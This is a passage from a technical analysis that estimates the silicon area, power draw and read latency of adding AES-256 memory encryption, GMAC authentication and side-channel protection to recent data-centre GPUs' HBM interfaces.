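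On the accelerators of 2026, the engines' power rises in proportion to the bandwidth unless the energy per bit falls. Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the B200. The engines would take the same share of the chip's power only if the power limit were 2,400 W for Rubin and about 2,900 W for the MI455X. Both chips use newer processes, which should lower these thresholds a little.

The memory is a useful comparison because its power also grows with bandwidth. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* reports measurements on three H200 GPUs running a program that did little except read memory. The HBM drew 248 W on average while delivering 4.52 TB/s, or 6.9 pJ per bit. The paper also estimates, from a model, that HBM4 uses about 6.2 to 6.7 pJ per bit, depending on the speed of each wire. HBM4's lower voltages save energy, but its higher speeds offset most of the saving.

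Other figures for HBM3E are lower. *RPU* (2026), which proposes an inference chip, compares its memory model with a reported value of 3.44 pJ per bit, but that value may cover only part of what a GPU's power sensor counts as memory. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) measured about 220 W for the H200's memory under a program that both reads and writes. That is at least 5.6 pJ per bit, since the memory's full bandwidth is 4.89 TB/s, so the higher figure is the better guide to a GPU in use.

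The next table compares the engines' power with the memory's at full bandwidth. It uses 6.9 pJ per bit for the first three GPUs' memory and 6.7 pJ per bit for HBM4.

| Accelerator | Bandwidth | AES-256 engines | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 8–27 W | about 180 W |
| NVIDIA H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 12–38 W | about 260 W |
| NVIDIA B200 and B300 | 8 TB/s | 19–64 W | about 440 W |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 19.2 TB/s | 46–154 W | about 1,030 W |
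| AMD MI455X | 23.3 TB/s | 56–186 W | about 1,250 W |

Encrypting a bit would take 4% to 15% as much energy as fetching it from HBM. A GPU maker that can power and cool a kilowatt of memory can probably power and cool the engines too, though their power draw would be noticeable at the upper end of the range.

### Ciphertext on the memory wires

Encryption may also make the memory use more power. A wire uses energy when its value changes, and ciphertext changes half the wires on average from one transfer to the next, while unencrypted data often changes fewer. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* reports that current in the tested HBM2 chips rose almost linearly with the number of data wires that changed. Going from 2 to 64 changing wires increased the current by 32% for reads and 82% for writes.

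For a language model, the increase in memory power depends on how random the weights already look. If unencrypted weights changed 24 of 64 wires per transfer and encryption raised this to 32, the read current on the HBM2 chips would rise by about 4%. If the same percentage held for the B200's memory, the increase would be roughly 15 to 20 W, about as much as the optimistic estimate for the engines. Weights stored in 4-bit or 8-bit formats probably look more random than this before encryption, so the increase would be smaller. It would be larger for memory full of zeros.

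Ujeniya and colleagues found that the power draw of a whole GPU differed by up to 100 W between constant and random data. Most of that difference wouldn't apply here, because the caches and compute units would still handle unencrypted data.

### When the memory is partly idle

The power rule gives the maximum. An engine without data to encrypt uses only leakage and whatever its clock draws. With u for the share of the bandwidth in use and i for an idle engine's power as a share of its full power:

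P = e × R × (i + (1 − i) × u)

Two sources give very different values for i. Warunjikar and Desai's simulated engine draws 0.16 mW when idle and 240 mW when busy, so i would be about 1/1,500. But their circuit has no central clock, and transistors at 130 nm leak little compared with those of recent processes. In the CPU study by Yitbarek and colleagues, at most about a fifth of the power didn't depend on traffic. If i is a fifth, which is a cautious value, engines that draw 19 to 64 W at full bandwidth would draw 12 to 38 W at half bandwidth and 4 to 13 W when the memory is idle. Switching off the clock of idle engines would lower their idle power.

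Text generation keeps the memory busiest, but it doesn't necessarily push a GPU to its power limit. In tests by Ujeniya and colleagues, a program limited by memory bandwidth reached the H200's peak bandwidth at about 550 W, 150 W below the limit. An H100 with slower memory needed only about 350 W. In both cases, the engines' power would fit within the remaining power budget without slowing the program.

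A GPU running a language model draws more power when it serves many users at once, because its compute units do more work for each byte of weights. *The 1/W Law* cites measurements of an H100 that drew 300 W with one request in progress and 600 W with 128. It assumes that the B200 would draw the same fractions of its power limit, which gives 430 and 860 W. On that projection, even a heavily loaded B200 would have 140 W to spare, more than twice the highest estimate for the engines. But the projection has an uncertainty of 20%, so the GPU could already be at its limit. Even if there is room under the limit, the operator would have to pay for the extra power. In a data centre with 100,000 such GPUs, the engines would add 2 to 6 MW at full bandwidth, before cooling.

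### What a power-limited GPU loses

Encryption slows the GPU when it is already at its power limit, as it often is when multiplying large matrices. Ujeniya and colleagues ran such multiplications on 16 H100s and 16 H200s with power limits from 200 to 700 W. Between 500 and 700 W, each additional 100 W made the GPUs about 10% faster. Near the top of that range, 1% more power makes them roughly 0.6% faster.

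If the same relation holds for a B200 at its 1,000 W limit, engines drawing 19 to 64 W would slow it by about 1% to 4%. This is the worst case, because it assumes that the memory runs at full bandwidth while the compute units use all the remaining power. Large matrix multiplications reuse data from the caches and leave much of the bandwidth unused. At a quarter of the bandwidth, engines that use a fifth of their full power when idle would draw 8 to 26 W and slow the GPU by 0.5% to 1.6%.

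The H100 and H200 in these tests have the same peak computing speed and 700 W limit, but the H200's faster memory draws more power. In the matrix tests, this left less power for the H200's compute units, so they ran at lower clock speeds and the H200 was slightly slower than the H100 at equal power limits. AES engines beside the memory controllers would similarly leave less power for the compute units.

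Programs that need both memory bandwidth and computation would come closest to the worst case. The same researchers trained a vision transformer, a model that processes images. Its training depended on memory bandwidth, but on the H200 it also reached the power limit and forced the clock down. During such a program, every watt used for encryption would leave one less for the compute units.

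## How much delay encryption adds to a memory read

An AES engine takes several nanoseconds to process a block. The part of that delay that GPU programs wait for, called the exposed latency, depends on when the engine can start. Direct encryption exposes the whole delay, while counter mode can hide nearly all of it. Even the whole delay is short compared with the time an HBM read takes without encryption.

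Yitbarek and colleagues' 2.4 GHz engine takes 5.4 ns for 64 bytes with AES-128 and 7.08 ns with AES-256. At 1 GHz, its 17 cycles for AES-256 would take 17 ns.

### The path of a read

In counter mode, the memory controller looks up the version number when a request arrives, then sends the read to the DRAM and the counter to the AES engine at the same time. The engine encrypts the counter while the DRAM fetches the ciphertext. Once the ciphertext arrives, only the XOR remains, which takes at most one clock cycle. Direct encryption adds more delay because all 10 or 14 rounds of the cipher must run after the data arrives.

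Let L be the engine's delay, t_c the time when the controller has the counter, and t_d the time when the data arrives, both measured from the moment the request reaches the controller. Leaving out the XOR:

Exposed latency in counter mode = max(0, t_c + L − t_d)

Exposed latency in direct encryption = L

If the counter is already on the chip, t_c is practically zero, and counter mode hides the delay completely as long as L is no longer than t_d. If the counter comes from memory and arrives together with the data, counter mode adds as much latency as direct encryption. If the counter arrives after the data, counter mode is slower than direct encryption.

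Writes matter much less, because a program can normally continue without waiting for its data to reach the DRAM.

### Measured read latency of HBM

Researchers measure memory latency with a chain of reads in which each read supplies the address of the next, so no two can overlap. *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100* (Manjunath and Ramachandra, 2026) reports a latency of about 353 ns on an H100. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports 656 clock cycles, or about 360 ns at 1.83 GHz, for the H800, a version of the same chip.

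On recent GPUs, the latency depends on where the data is. The H200's cache and memory are split into two halves, and the B200 and B300 each consist of two dies with their own memory controllers. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports these latencies for the H200 and B200 in clock cycles. The table converts them to time at 2 GHz, which matches the B200 clock implied by Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200* but is an assumption for the H200. The B300 figures come from *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

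| GPU | Read from the near half | Read from the far half | 7.08 ns as a share of the latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 245 ns | about 330 ns | 2.1–2.9% |
| B200 | about 275 ns | about 460 ns | 1.5–2.6% |
| B300 | 295 ns | 489 ns | 1.4–2.4% |

A read took 466 ns with the B300's default layout, which spreads data over both dies. If none of the AES-256 delay overlapped with the read, an engine running at 2.4 GHz would raise that to 473 ns, and even one at 1 GHz would add less than 4%.

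GPU makers have accepted much larger latency increases than encryption adds. Reading from the far die of a B300 takes 193 ns longer than reading from the near one, which is 27 times the delay of the AES-256 engine. Chips and Cheese found that the B200 had higher memory latency than the H100, the A100 and AMD's MI300X. It called the increase over the older NVIDIA chips modest and took that as a sign that the two-die design works well.

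### How much time the engine has

In counter mode, the engine can work during only part of the 466 ns, because much of that time passes before the request reaches the memory controller or after the data leaves it. In the B300 measurements, a read from the level-2 cache took 136 ns and a read from HBM on the same die took 295 ns. The difference, about 160 ns, is a rough estimate of the time spent in the controller, the DRAM and the wires between them, and an engine beside the controller can work during most of it.

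The DRAM's timing sets a lower limit on read latency. The CPU simulations in *Counter-light Memory Encryption* (Wang, Kotra et al., 2024) model server memory that takes 13.75 ns to read from an open row, another 13.75 ns if it has to open the row, and another 13.75 ns if it first has to close a different one. HBM uses the same kind of memory cell and has similar timings. An encryption engine that needs 7.08 ns could therefore start at the final read command and still finish before the data arrives. One that needs 17 ns would have to start a few nanoseconds earlier, while the request is still waiting in the controller's queue.

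In counter mode, the added delay depends mainly on whether the counter is on the chip, and rarely on the engine's speed. A model's weights share a single counter, a version number that fits in a register in each controller, but the counters for data that the GPU often rewrites may not all fit on the chip.

### When the counters are in memory

Yuan and colleagues simulated a GPU that kept counters in memory and had a 2 KB counter cache in each of its 32 partitions. Even without protection against tampering, counter mode reduced instructions per cycle by 33% on average. The largest drop was 66%, for a fluid simulation called lbm.

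As in their complete scheme, the cause was memory traffic, not AES, even though the counters took up only 1/128 as much space as the data. Yuan, Solihin and Zhou later explained how such small counters can cause so much traffic. One 128-byte block of counters covers 16 KB of consecutive addresses, but the GPU spreads those addresses over all 32 partitions in 256-byte pieces. Each partition therefore holds only 512 bytes of the 16 KB but has to fetch the whole counter block to decrypt them, which adds 25% to the traffic of a program that reads its data in order. A program that reads scattered 32-byte pieces may have to fetch four times as many counter bytes as data bytes. Writes add more traffic because every write changes a counter.

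Counters in memory also need protection, because an attacker who can reset one can make the controller reuse a keystream. When Yuan and colleagues added a tree of hashes to detect this, the average performance loss rose from 33% to 44%. *PSSM* (Yuan, Solihin and Zhou, 2021) later reduced the loss due to encryption alone from 29.5% to 5.2% by giving each partition its own counters and arranging them to suit the GPU's caches.

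Fetching counters can also bring back the latency that counter mode is supposed to hide. In CPU simulations by Wang, Kotra and colleagues, the counter arrived after the data on 22% of cache misses. One reason is that the controller requests a counter from DRAM only after failing to find it in the counter cache, when the data read is already under way. Fetching the counters for reads slowed programs by 7% on average, even though the simulated CPU kept a table of ready-made AES results and rarely had to wait for the cipher. To avoid this delay, the researchers stored each counter in the error-correction bits of its data block, so that the two always arrive together.

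### Why GPUs tolerate the delay

Direct encryption needs no counters, and Yuan and colleagues found that it slowed their simulated GPU very little. Programs lost 1.3% of their performance on average when every read was delayed by 40 cycles, and 5.9% when the delay was 160 cycles. Forty cycles are 35 ns at the simulated GPU's core clock and 47 ns at its memory clock, so even the shorter delay is at least five times that of the 2.4 GHz engine. If the loss shrinks in proportion to the delay, a 7 ns delay would reduce performance by 0.2% to 0.3%.

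The loss is small because a GPU can run other threads while some wait for memory. A streaming multiprocessor keeps many groups of 32 threads (warps) ready, up to 64 on NVIDIA's data centre GPUs. When one warp has to wait, the multiprocessor switches to another in the next cycle. A read that takes 473 ns instead of 466 ns makes no difference as long as enough other warps have work to do.

Three of the 14 benchmarks lost more than 10% at 160 cycles, each for its own reason:

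- nw, which compares DNA sequences, was too small a job to fill the GPU with threads, so there was often no other warp to switch to.
- streamcluster missed the level-2 cache on 97% of its accesses, so nearly all of its reads included the delay.
- b+tree, which searches an index, used only about 13% of the memory bandwidth, but its warps spent 12% more cycles waiting for data.

Text generation also uses memory heavily. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, ran two Mistral models on a B200 with 32 requests at a time and measured 48% to 72% of peak memory bandwidth, depending on the number format. Yuan and colleagues classify programs above 50% as memory-intensive. But the software knows in advance the order in which a language model reads its weights, so it can request them well before the model needs them.

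The delay could still slow the model wherever one step has to finish before the next can begin, because the GPU starts the next step with no reads under way. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers and ten such steps per layer, one extra 7 ns wait at each step would add 7 microseconds per token. That is less than 0.1% of the 12.5 milliseconds it takes to read 100 GB of weights at 8 TB/s.

### The same delay on a CPU

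CPUs are much more sensitive to an exposed delay. Wang, Kotra and colleagues tested an Intel Xeon Silver 4314 with and without Total Memory Encryption, which uses AES-XTS. Their program followed a chain of addresses through 128 MB of memory, too much to fit in the CPU's 24 MB cache, and they switched off prefetching so that nothing could hide the delay. Encryption added 10 ns to each read.

This measurement was made on a product, so it includes whatever else encryption adds to the path between memory and cache. An engine running at about 1 GHz would take ten nanoseconds for the ten rounds of AES-128, nearly twice the 5.4 ns of Yitbarek and colleagues' synthesised design. A GPU designer can probably expect a similar delay.

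On the same machine, twelve programs with irregular memory access, most of them graph algorithms, ran 9% slower on average with encryption. In a simulation of AES-256 with a delay of 14 ns, the average performance loss was 13%. Programs with more regular access patterns lost about 3% in simulation, because the CPU could predict their reads and start them early.

On the GPU, Yuan and colleagues found an average loss of 6% with a delay more than ten times as long. A CPU core runs only one or two threads, so it soon runs out of work when a program has to wait for data. CPU memory also responds faster, typically in around 100 ns, so a 10 ns delay is a tenth of that time, whereas it would be about 2% on a B300.

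Synopsys advertises a much shorter delay than the one measured on the Xeon. *Securing Every Memory Path* (Neustadter, 2026) reports that AES-XTS adds as little as two clock cycles when built into the company's controllers for DDR and similar memory. To decrypt a read that quickly, the controller would have to complete at least five rounds of the cipher per cycle after the ciphertext arrives. Neustadter doesn't explain how it would do this, and the figure may apply to writes, or only to the delay that remains after overlap with other work. The article gives no figure for HBM.

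### Keeping the bandwidth full

A longer latency can reduce bandwidth unless the GPU has more reads under way at the same time. Manjunath and Ramachandra describe the relation with Little's law, a rule from queueing theory:

data in flight = bandwidth × latency

At 8 TB/s and 466 ns, 3.73 MB of data must be in flight at any moment, or about 25 KB for each of the B300's 148 multiprocessors. An exposed delay of 7.08 ns raises the total by:

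8 × 10¹² bytes/s × 7.08 × 10⁻⁹ s ≈ 57 KB

To sustain 8 TB/s despite the encryption delay, each multiprocessor needs about 380 more bytes in flight, or three 128-byte cache lines. If the engines run at 1 GHz and take 17 ns, the extra data in flight rises to 136 KB across the whole GPU.

The chip doesn't need a separate buffer for data passing through the AES engines, because their pipeline stages hold it. Handling 8 TB/s at 2 GHz takes 250 pipelined AES-256 engines, each with 14 stages that hold 16 bytes each. Together they hold 56,000 bytes, the amount that arrives in the 7 ns a block spends in the pipeline. The multiprocessors only have to issue their requests a little earlier to hide this delay.

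If a program can't issue more requests, its bandwidth falls instead. With 3.73 MB in flight and a latency of 473 ns, the GPU reads 7.88 TB/s, a loss of 1.5%. This is a reasonable upper estimate of the bandwidth that a program streaming model weights would lose to direct encryption with a fast engine.

Most programs can probably avoid part of that loss, but issuing more requests doesn't always help. On the H100, Manjunath and Ramachandra found that ordinary loads reached their highest bandwidth when each thread issued two at a time. Bandwidth fell by 35% when each thread issued eight, for reasons they did not identify. Asynchronous copies, which move data into a multiprocessor's local memory without reserving registers for it, achieved 2.1 to 2.9 times the bandwidth of ordinary loads with many requests in flight. Software that already streams weights this way is less likely to lose bandwidth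 when encryption adds a few nanoseconds to each read.

### Keystream that is ready too early

Counter mode has the opposite problem if the engine starts too soon. The controller then has to store the keystream until the data arrives, and a keystream is as large as the data it decrypts. If it is ready 100 ns early at 8 TB/s, the GPU needs:

8 × 10¹² bytes/s × 100 × 10⁻⁹ s = 800 KB

This is 3,125 bytes for each of the 256 pseudo-channels, enough for about 98 reads of 32 bytes. The total, 0.8 MB, is 0.6% of the B200's level-2 cache. It grows in proportion to bandwidth, so NVIDIA's Rubin would need 1.9 MB at 19.2 TB/s.

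A delay of 100 ns is realistic for an engine that starts as soon as a request reaches the controller, because requests often wait in a queue before the DRAM serves them. Controllers also reorder requests, for example to finish all reads from an open row before closing it. Keystreams produced in order of arrival would then be in the wrong order, so the controller would need extra logic to match them with the data.

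Both problems become much smaller if the engine starts when the controller sends the read command to the DRAM. By then the order is final, and the data follows after a fixed time. If that time is 13.75 ns, as in the CPU simulation, and the engine takes 7.08 ns, the keystream would be ready 6.7 ns before the data, and the buffers would shrink from 800 KB to 53 KB. Before the read command, the controller needs to keep only the address, which is already in its queue, and the version number. Together they take up less space than the keystream. A slower engine would have to start before the read command, but only a small part of the queue would need to be in final order by then.

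### When requests bunch on one channel

GPUs spread consecutive addresses over their memory channels to keep all the channels busy. Fan and colleagues found that the H200 and B200 distribute memory between their two halves in 4 KB pieces, and the GPU simulated in *PSSM* switches partitions every 256 bytes. Sometimes many requests still go to the same part of memory, which GPU programmers call partition camping. Wang, Zhou and colleagues produced an extreme case on a B300 by placing all of a program's data on one die, which reduced the program's read bandwidth from 6,975 to 3,373 GB/s.

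When many reads arrive at once, queueing adds far more delay than the cipher does. If 100 reads of 32 bytes reach one pseudo-channel together, each occupies the channel for one nanosecond at 8 Gb/s per wire, so the last one waits about 100 ns. Direct encryption adds 7 ns whether or not a read has to queue. Counter mode adds no delay if the engine can keep up with the channel.

If the engine runs at only half the channel's speed, counter mode can't hide the delay either. In a burst of 100 reads, the DRAM would deliver the last piece of data after about 114 ns, including 14 ns for the access itself. The engine would need about 207 ns to produce all 100 keystreams, even if it started on the first request immediately, so the last read would wait an extra 93 ns. This can happen even on a GPU that uses little of its bandwidth on average, because the delay depends only on the length of the burst.

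The slowest reads can hold up a whole computation, because a step of a model can't finish until all its data has arrived. In one of Manjunath and Ramachandra's tests, extra memory traffic from the same multiprocessor hardly changed the median latency but made the slowest 1% of reads take longer. AES engines slower than their memory channels would delay those reads further.

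## What a complete encryption unit adds to the bare engines

The estimates of 2 to 5 mm² and 19 to 64 W for 8 TB/s cover only the circuits that compute AES-256, which a memory controller can't use on their own. The product sheet for Secure-IC's *AES-GCM MULTI-BOOSTER*, a commercial encryption unit, shows an AES core with key management, input and output buffers, and a multiplier for authentication. The unit reaches 2 terabits per second, so 8 TB/s would take 32 of them, or two for each of Blackwell Ultra's 16 memory controllers. Secure-IC doesn't give the unit's area.

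### Keys, buffers, test logic and spares

A pipelined AES-256 engine works on 14 blocks at once, each in a different round, so it needs all its round keys at the same time. The 15 round keys, including the one for the XOR before the first round, total 1,920 bits. Storing them at five or six gates per bit takes about a tenth as many gates as a 100,000-gate engine. If each of 500 engines had its own copy, the copies would occupy about 0.2 mm² at the H100's transistor density. Engines in one controller could share a copy, but 1,920 wires would then have to run to each engine. CAST's *AES-GCM Authenticated Encrypt/Decrypt Engine*, a data sheet for another commercial design, notes that software can derive the round keys instead of hardware if the key rarely changes.

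Changing the key makes everything in memory unreadable unless the GPU re-encrypts it. On AMD's MI455X, reading and rewriting all 432 GB would take about 37 milliseconds. A GPU that changes keys only between users avoids re-encryption, because it wipes the memory then anyway. Supporting several users at once is a bigger problem. NVIDIA lets operators divide a data centre GPU among up to seven users, and storing seven sets of round keys in every engine would add about 74,000 gates to each, three quarters of the engine's size. Sharing the sets between engines would save most of that, but each pipeline stage would still need a key selector, since neighbouring stages may be processing different users' data.

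The buffers that hold finished keystream until the data arrives need 53 to 800 KB, depending on how early the engines start. Built from cache cells, 800 KB would take up about 0.3 mm². Small buffers use space less efficiently, and 53 KB of ordinary storage cells would take up about 0.1 mm².

A GPU's memory interface and caches normally run on different clocks, and data passing between them needs a small buffer that both sides can use safely. Engines that run on the memory controller's clock need no additional buffers. CAST's gate counts assume a single clock for the whole circuit. If the engines had their own clock, each pseudo-channel would need two more buffers. Assuming each buffer holds eight 32-byte entries, the 512 additional buffers would occupy about 0.2 mm² in total and delay each read by a few cycles.

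The area estimate for the bare engines includes their internal wiring, because Intel measured a finished layout and the scaling used the densities of finished chips. CAST's gate counts don't include it, because they come from synthesis, before layout. The wiring outside the engines depends on their location. If the engines are beside the memory controller, the data already passes close by, so the main new wires are those for keys and counters.

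Test logic makes an engine 4% to 7% larger if it adds one or two gates per storage cell. A pipelined AES-256 engine has about 3,700 of these cells for its stages and round keys. Manufacturers link the cells into long chains to load test values and read back the results. The chains could also expose the keys, so the chip has to lock the chains or erase the keys before a test.

Spare engines would probably be worth their area. A defective engine makes its pseudo-channel unusable. If a process leaves one defect per 10 cm² of silicon, about one GPU in 200 would have a defect somewhere in 5 mm² of engines. One spare per memory controller would save most of those GPUs and add 3% to the engine count at 1 GHz or 6% at 2 GHz.

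Together, these additions take up roughly 0.7 to 1.4 mm². They add less to power than to area, because spare engines and test logic are idle in normal use and round keys rarely change. Each bit of keystream passes through perhaps two extra storage cells after 14 rounds of AES. Even if each cell used as much energy as a whole round, power would rise by only a seventh, or 3 to 9 W.

### Authentication at full bandwidth

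Counter mode hides data but doesn't protect it from changes. An attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. To detect this, the controller can store a tag with each piece of data and check it on every read.

GMAC, the authentication part of AES-GCM, produces a 16-byte tag by multiplying the ciphertext by a secret number H in a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements. For the four pieces of ciphertext in a 64-byte memory block, with N as a number that never repeats:

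Y = (C₀ ⊗ H⁴) ⊕ (C₁ ⊗ H³) ⊕ (C₂ ⊗ H²) ⊕ (C₃ ⊗ H)

tag = Y ⊕ AES(K, N)

(The standard also adds a term for the length of the data and raises each power of H by one. A controller whose blocks all have the same length can compute that term once.)

The hardware multiplies C₀ by H, XORs the result with C₁, multiplies by H again, and so on, so it doesn't need to calculate the powers of H separately. This takes one multiplication per AES block. At full bandwidth, every pipelined AES engine therefore needs a multiplier that finishes in one cycle. This multiplier is large because it combines each of the 128 bits of H with each of the 128 bits of data, using 16,384 AND gates and about as many XORs. Each tag also takes one more AES operation, so with a tag for every 64 bytes, the GPU would need 625 AES engines at 1 GHz instead of 500.

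*SecureLoop* gives the area and energy of three AES-GCM engines, each made up of an AES circuit and a multiplier. The last two columns of the table are derived from its figures.

| Engine | Cycles per block, AES / multiplier | Gates, AES + multiplier | Energy per block, AES + multiplier | Gates for one block per cycle | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined | 1 / 1 | 78,800 + 60,100 | 165.1 + 57.7 pJ | 138,900 | 1.7 pJ |
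| Parallel (iterative) | 11 / 8 | 9,200 + 9,700 | 194.6 + 82.4 pJ | 178,800 | 2.2 pJ |
| Serial | 336 / 128 | 3,000 + 3,300 | 768 + 345.6 pJ | 1,430,400 | 8.7 pJ |

In the pipelined engine, authentication adds 76% to the area of the AES circuit and 35% to its energy. AES-256 has 40% more rounds than AES-128 but uses the same multiplier, so authentication adds only about 54% to its area and 25% to its energy. At 8 TB/s, authentication would add 1.1 to 2.7 mm² and 5 to 16 W. Petrie and Aarne more cautiously allow half the energy of AES for authentication, which would raise the upper power estimate to 32 W. With the keys, buffers and other additions, the complete unit would occupy 3.8 to 9.1 mm² and draw 27 to 105 W.

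CAST's data sheet provides a check from a newer process. At 7 nm, its pipelined AES-GCM design has 257,711 gates, including key expansion, and handles 217.6 Gb/s at 1.7 GHz. Matching 8 TB/s would take 295 copies, or 76 million gates, about 50% more than the 50 million in the gate-count estimate for bare engines. At the H100's density, they would occupy 3.1 mm² before test logic, spares and buffers, which is close to the lower end of the range.

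### Tags and the size of authentication blocks

Tags use memory bandwidth as well as silicon. A 16-byte tag for every 64 bytes would leave 6.4 of the 8 TB/s for data, whereas a tag for every 4 KB would use 0.4% of the traffic. But a 4 KB block takes 131 ns to arrive on one pseudo-channel, and the controller can't check the tag until it has the whole block. If it held back the data until then, it would add that delay to reads and need at least 1 MB of buffers across the GPU.

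*SquareLoop* (Strzeszynski, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose the size and shape of these authentication blocks. It uses *SecureLoop*'s parallel engine and gives no area or energy figures of its own. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* repeats *SecureLoop*'s figures for the parallel engine, so neither later paper provides independent evidence of the area or energy that authentication hardware needs.

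*SquareLoop* shows that adding engines may not help if the authentication blocks are too large. With two engines per type of data, the accelerator ran a simulated layer of an image-recognition network 12 times slower than without encryption, while 32 engines removed almost all of the delay. With large authentication blocks chosen for a single engine, the layer remained about three times slower however many engines the accelerator had. Strzeszynski and colleagues assumed that one engine had to process each block from start to finish. A GPU designer could avoid this limit by having different engines compute separate terms of Y and then XORing the results.

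*Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* proposes a way to use large blocks without holding back data. The hardware decrypts each piece and passes it on immediately, while XORing together the tags for a whole network layer. When the layer is finished, the hardware compares the result with a single stored tag and discards the layer's output if they differ. In simulations, the complete method reduced the memory traffic for tags and similar data by 91.2%. The method would suit model weights that a GPU reads in full for every token. Models that use only some of their weights for each token would need a tag for each part they use separately.

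### Giving up on-chip memory for encryption

Authenticated encryption would add a much smaller percentage to the logic of a GPU than to that of a small accelerator. *MGX* (2020) reports that an AES-256 core with GMAC added 16.3% to the lookup tables of an AI accelerator on an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable logic. That core handles 8 Gb/s, one eight-thousandth of the 8 TB/s a GPU needs. *SecureLoop* calculates that three pipelined AES-GCM engines would add about 35% to the logic of Eyeriss, a low-power accelerator.

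On a chip that small, encryption competes with on-chip memory for space. Lee and colleagues simulated accelerators with buffers of 16, 32 and 131 KB. An accelerator with a smaller buffer has to fetch more data through the encryption engine. This slowed the accelerator when it used the parallel engine, but slowed it little when it used a pipelined one. Many of the designs with the best trade-off between area and speed therefore had a small buffer and pipelined engines. Adding arithmetic units to a design with a slow engine was a poor use of area, because the engine couldn't supply them with data fast enough.

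The trade would probably be even better for a GPU that generates text. The complete unit takes up 3.8 to 9.1 mm², which could instead hold roughly 11 to 26 MB of cache, or 9% to 21% of what the B200 has. Losing that much cache would slow text generation far less than using encryption engines that couldn't keep up with the memory.

### Attackers who measure power or inject faults

None of these AES-GCM figures includes protection against an attacker who measures the chip's power consumption. Strzeszynski and colleagues exclude such attacks, and MIT's *Accelerating AI tasks while preserving data security* describes resistance to them as future work for *SecureLoop*. This is a serious omission for encrypted HBM, because anyone who can tap the wires inside a GPU package can probably measure its power too.

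A circuit's power varies slightly with the values it processes. In differential power analysis, an attacker records many encryptions, guesses one byte of the key and checks whether the measured power varies as it would if the guess were right. Each byte has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can recover the key one byte at a time. *Exploiting the Physical Disparity* found that power analysis and fault analysis recovered the keys of every memory and disk encryption scheme it examined, including XTS. It also tested the method by measuring electromagnetic signals during disk encryption.

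Masking splits each intermediate value into two or more random shares, which reveal the value only when combined. The circuit processes the shares separately, so its power draw at any moment no longer depends directly on the secret value.

XORs are easy to mask because the hardware can apply them to each share separately. S-boxes are much harder, and *A 7-Gbps SCA-Resistant Multiplicative-Masked AES Engine in Intel 4 CMOS* puts the area overhead of masking them conventionally at more than 100%. Intel's engine hides values by multiplying them by random numbers instead of XORing them, which simplifies the S-box's main step, finding an inverse. But zero multiplied by any number is still zero, so the engine needs extra circuits to disguise it. The engine is 65% larger and 4% slower than an unprotected one, and power and electromagnetic attacks on it took at least 34,000 times as long.

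In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the circuit and compares its wrong output with the correct one. The engine in *A 4.7-to-5.3Gbps Fault-Injection Attack Resistant AES-256 Engine* repeats each round's calculation in a different but equivalent form of the finite field, so a fault is unlikely to change both results in the same way. The engine has an area overhead of 12%. With masking added, it showed no leakage in one billion power traces. Counter mode makes the basic attack harder because the chip never encrypts outgoing data with the same counter twice.

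The next table applies these overheads to the estimate for 8 TB/s. Each row includes the overheads in the rows above it, except that the last row replaces Intel's masking with conventional masking. The published abstracts don't give power overheads for the protected engines, so the last three rows assume that energy per bit rises by the same percentage as area.

| Unit for AES-256 at 8 TB/s | Area | Power |
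|---|---|---|
| Bare engines | 2–5 mm² | 19–64 W |
| With keys, buffers, clock crossings, test logic and spares | 2.7–6.4 mm² | 22–73 W |
| With authentication | 3.8–9.1 mm² | 27–105 W |
| With fault detection, 12% | 4.3–10 mm² | 30–118 W |
| With Intel's masking, 65% and 4% slower | 7.3–17 mm² | 50–194 W |
| With conventional masking instead, 100% | 8.5–20 mm² | 60–235 W |

Even 20 mm² is only about 1.3% of the B200's silicon. It would fit in a strip less than a quarter of a millimetre deep along the 88 mm of die edge that faces the HBM stacks. The power is harder to accept, since 50 to 235 W is 5% to 24% of the B200's limit. Random voltage changes like those on Galois' G1 chip might save some of that power because, apart from losses in the voltage regulators, they mainly reduce speed, which extra area can make up for.

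The table also applies the masking overhead to the authentication hardware, which is a guess. Masking a multiplier by splitting H into two shares would roughly double it. *Side-Channel Attack-Resistant HMAC-SHA256 Accelerator With Boolean and Arithmetic Masking*, which covers a different authentication method, likewise reports overheads above 100% for earlier masked designs.

### From small protected engines to pipelined ones

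Intel measured the 65% and 12% overheads on engines that encrypt roughly 7 and 5 Gb/s. Reaching 8 TB/s would take more than 9,000 of either, so a GPU designer would want to protect pipelined engines instead, and their overheads could be quite different.

A small engine may be able to repeat a calculation on hardware it already has. If the 12% depends on this, a pipelined engine would need a second copy of much of its circuitry, because all its stages are busy in every cycle. Intel's 100 Gb/s engine, which detects faults without slowing down, suggests that checks that take less area are possible, but its abstract doesn't give the area they add.

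Masked S-boxes also need registers between their internal steps, because shares that arrive at slightly different times can briefly reveal the value they hide. In a pipeline, the rest of the block has to pass through matching registers. *MaskedHLS* (2024), a tool that generates masked circuits from C code, produced AES S-boxes 33 to 56 times as large as an unmasked one. The registers alone made them nearly seven times larger on average. If a GPU's engines used S-boxes that size, and masking doubled everything else, the bare engines would grow from 2–5 mm² to roughly 35–150 mm². Intel's engine shows that careful hand design can add far less area, but Intel hasn't published the same figures for a pipelined masked engine.

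Generating random numbers could be an even bigger obstacle, because masked S-boxes usually need fresh random bits for each lookup. At 8 TB/s, AES-256 performs 112 trillion S-box lookups per second. If each used one random byte, the GPU would have to generate 112 TB/s of random data, 14 times its memory bandwidth. Designers can reuse some random bits, but they have to show that this doesn't weaken the masking.

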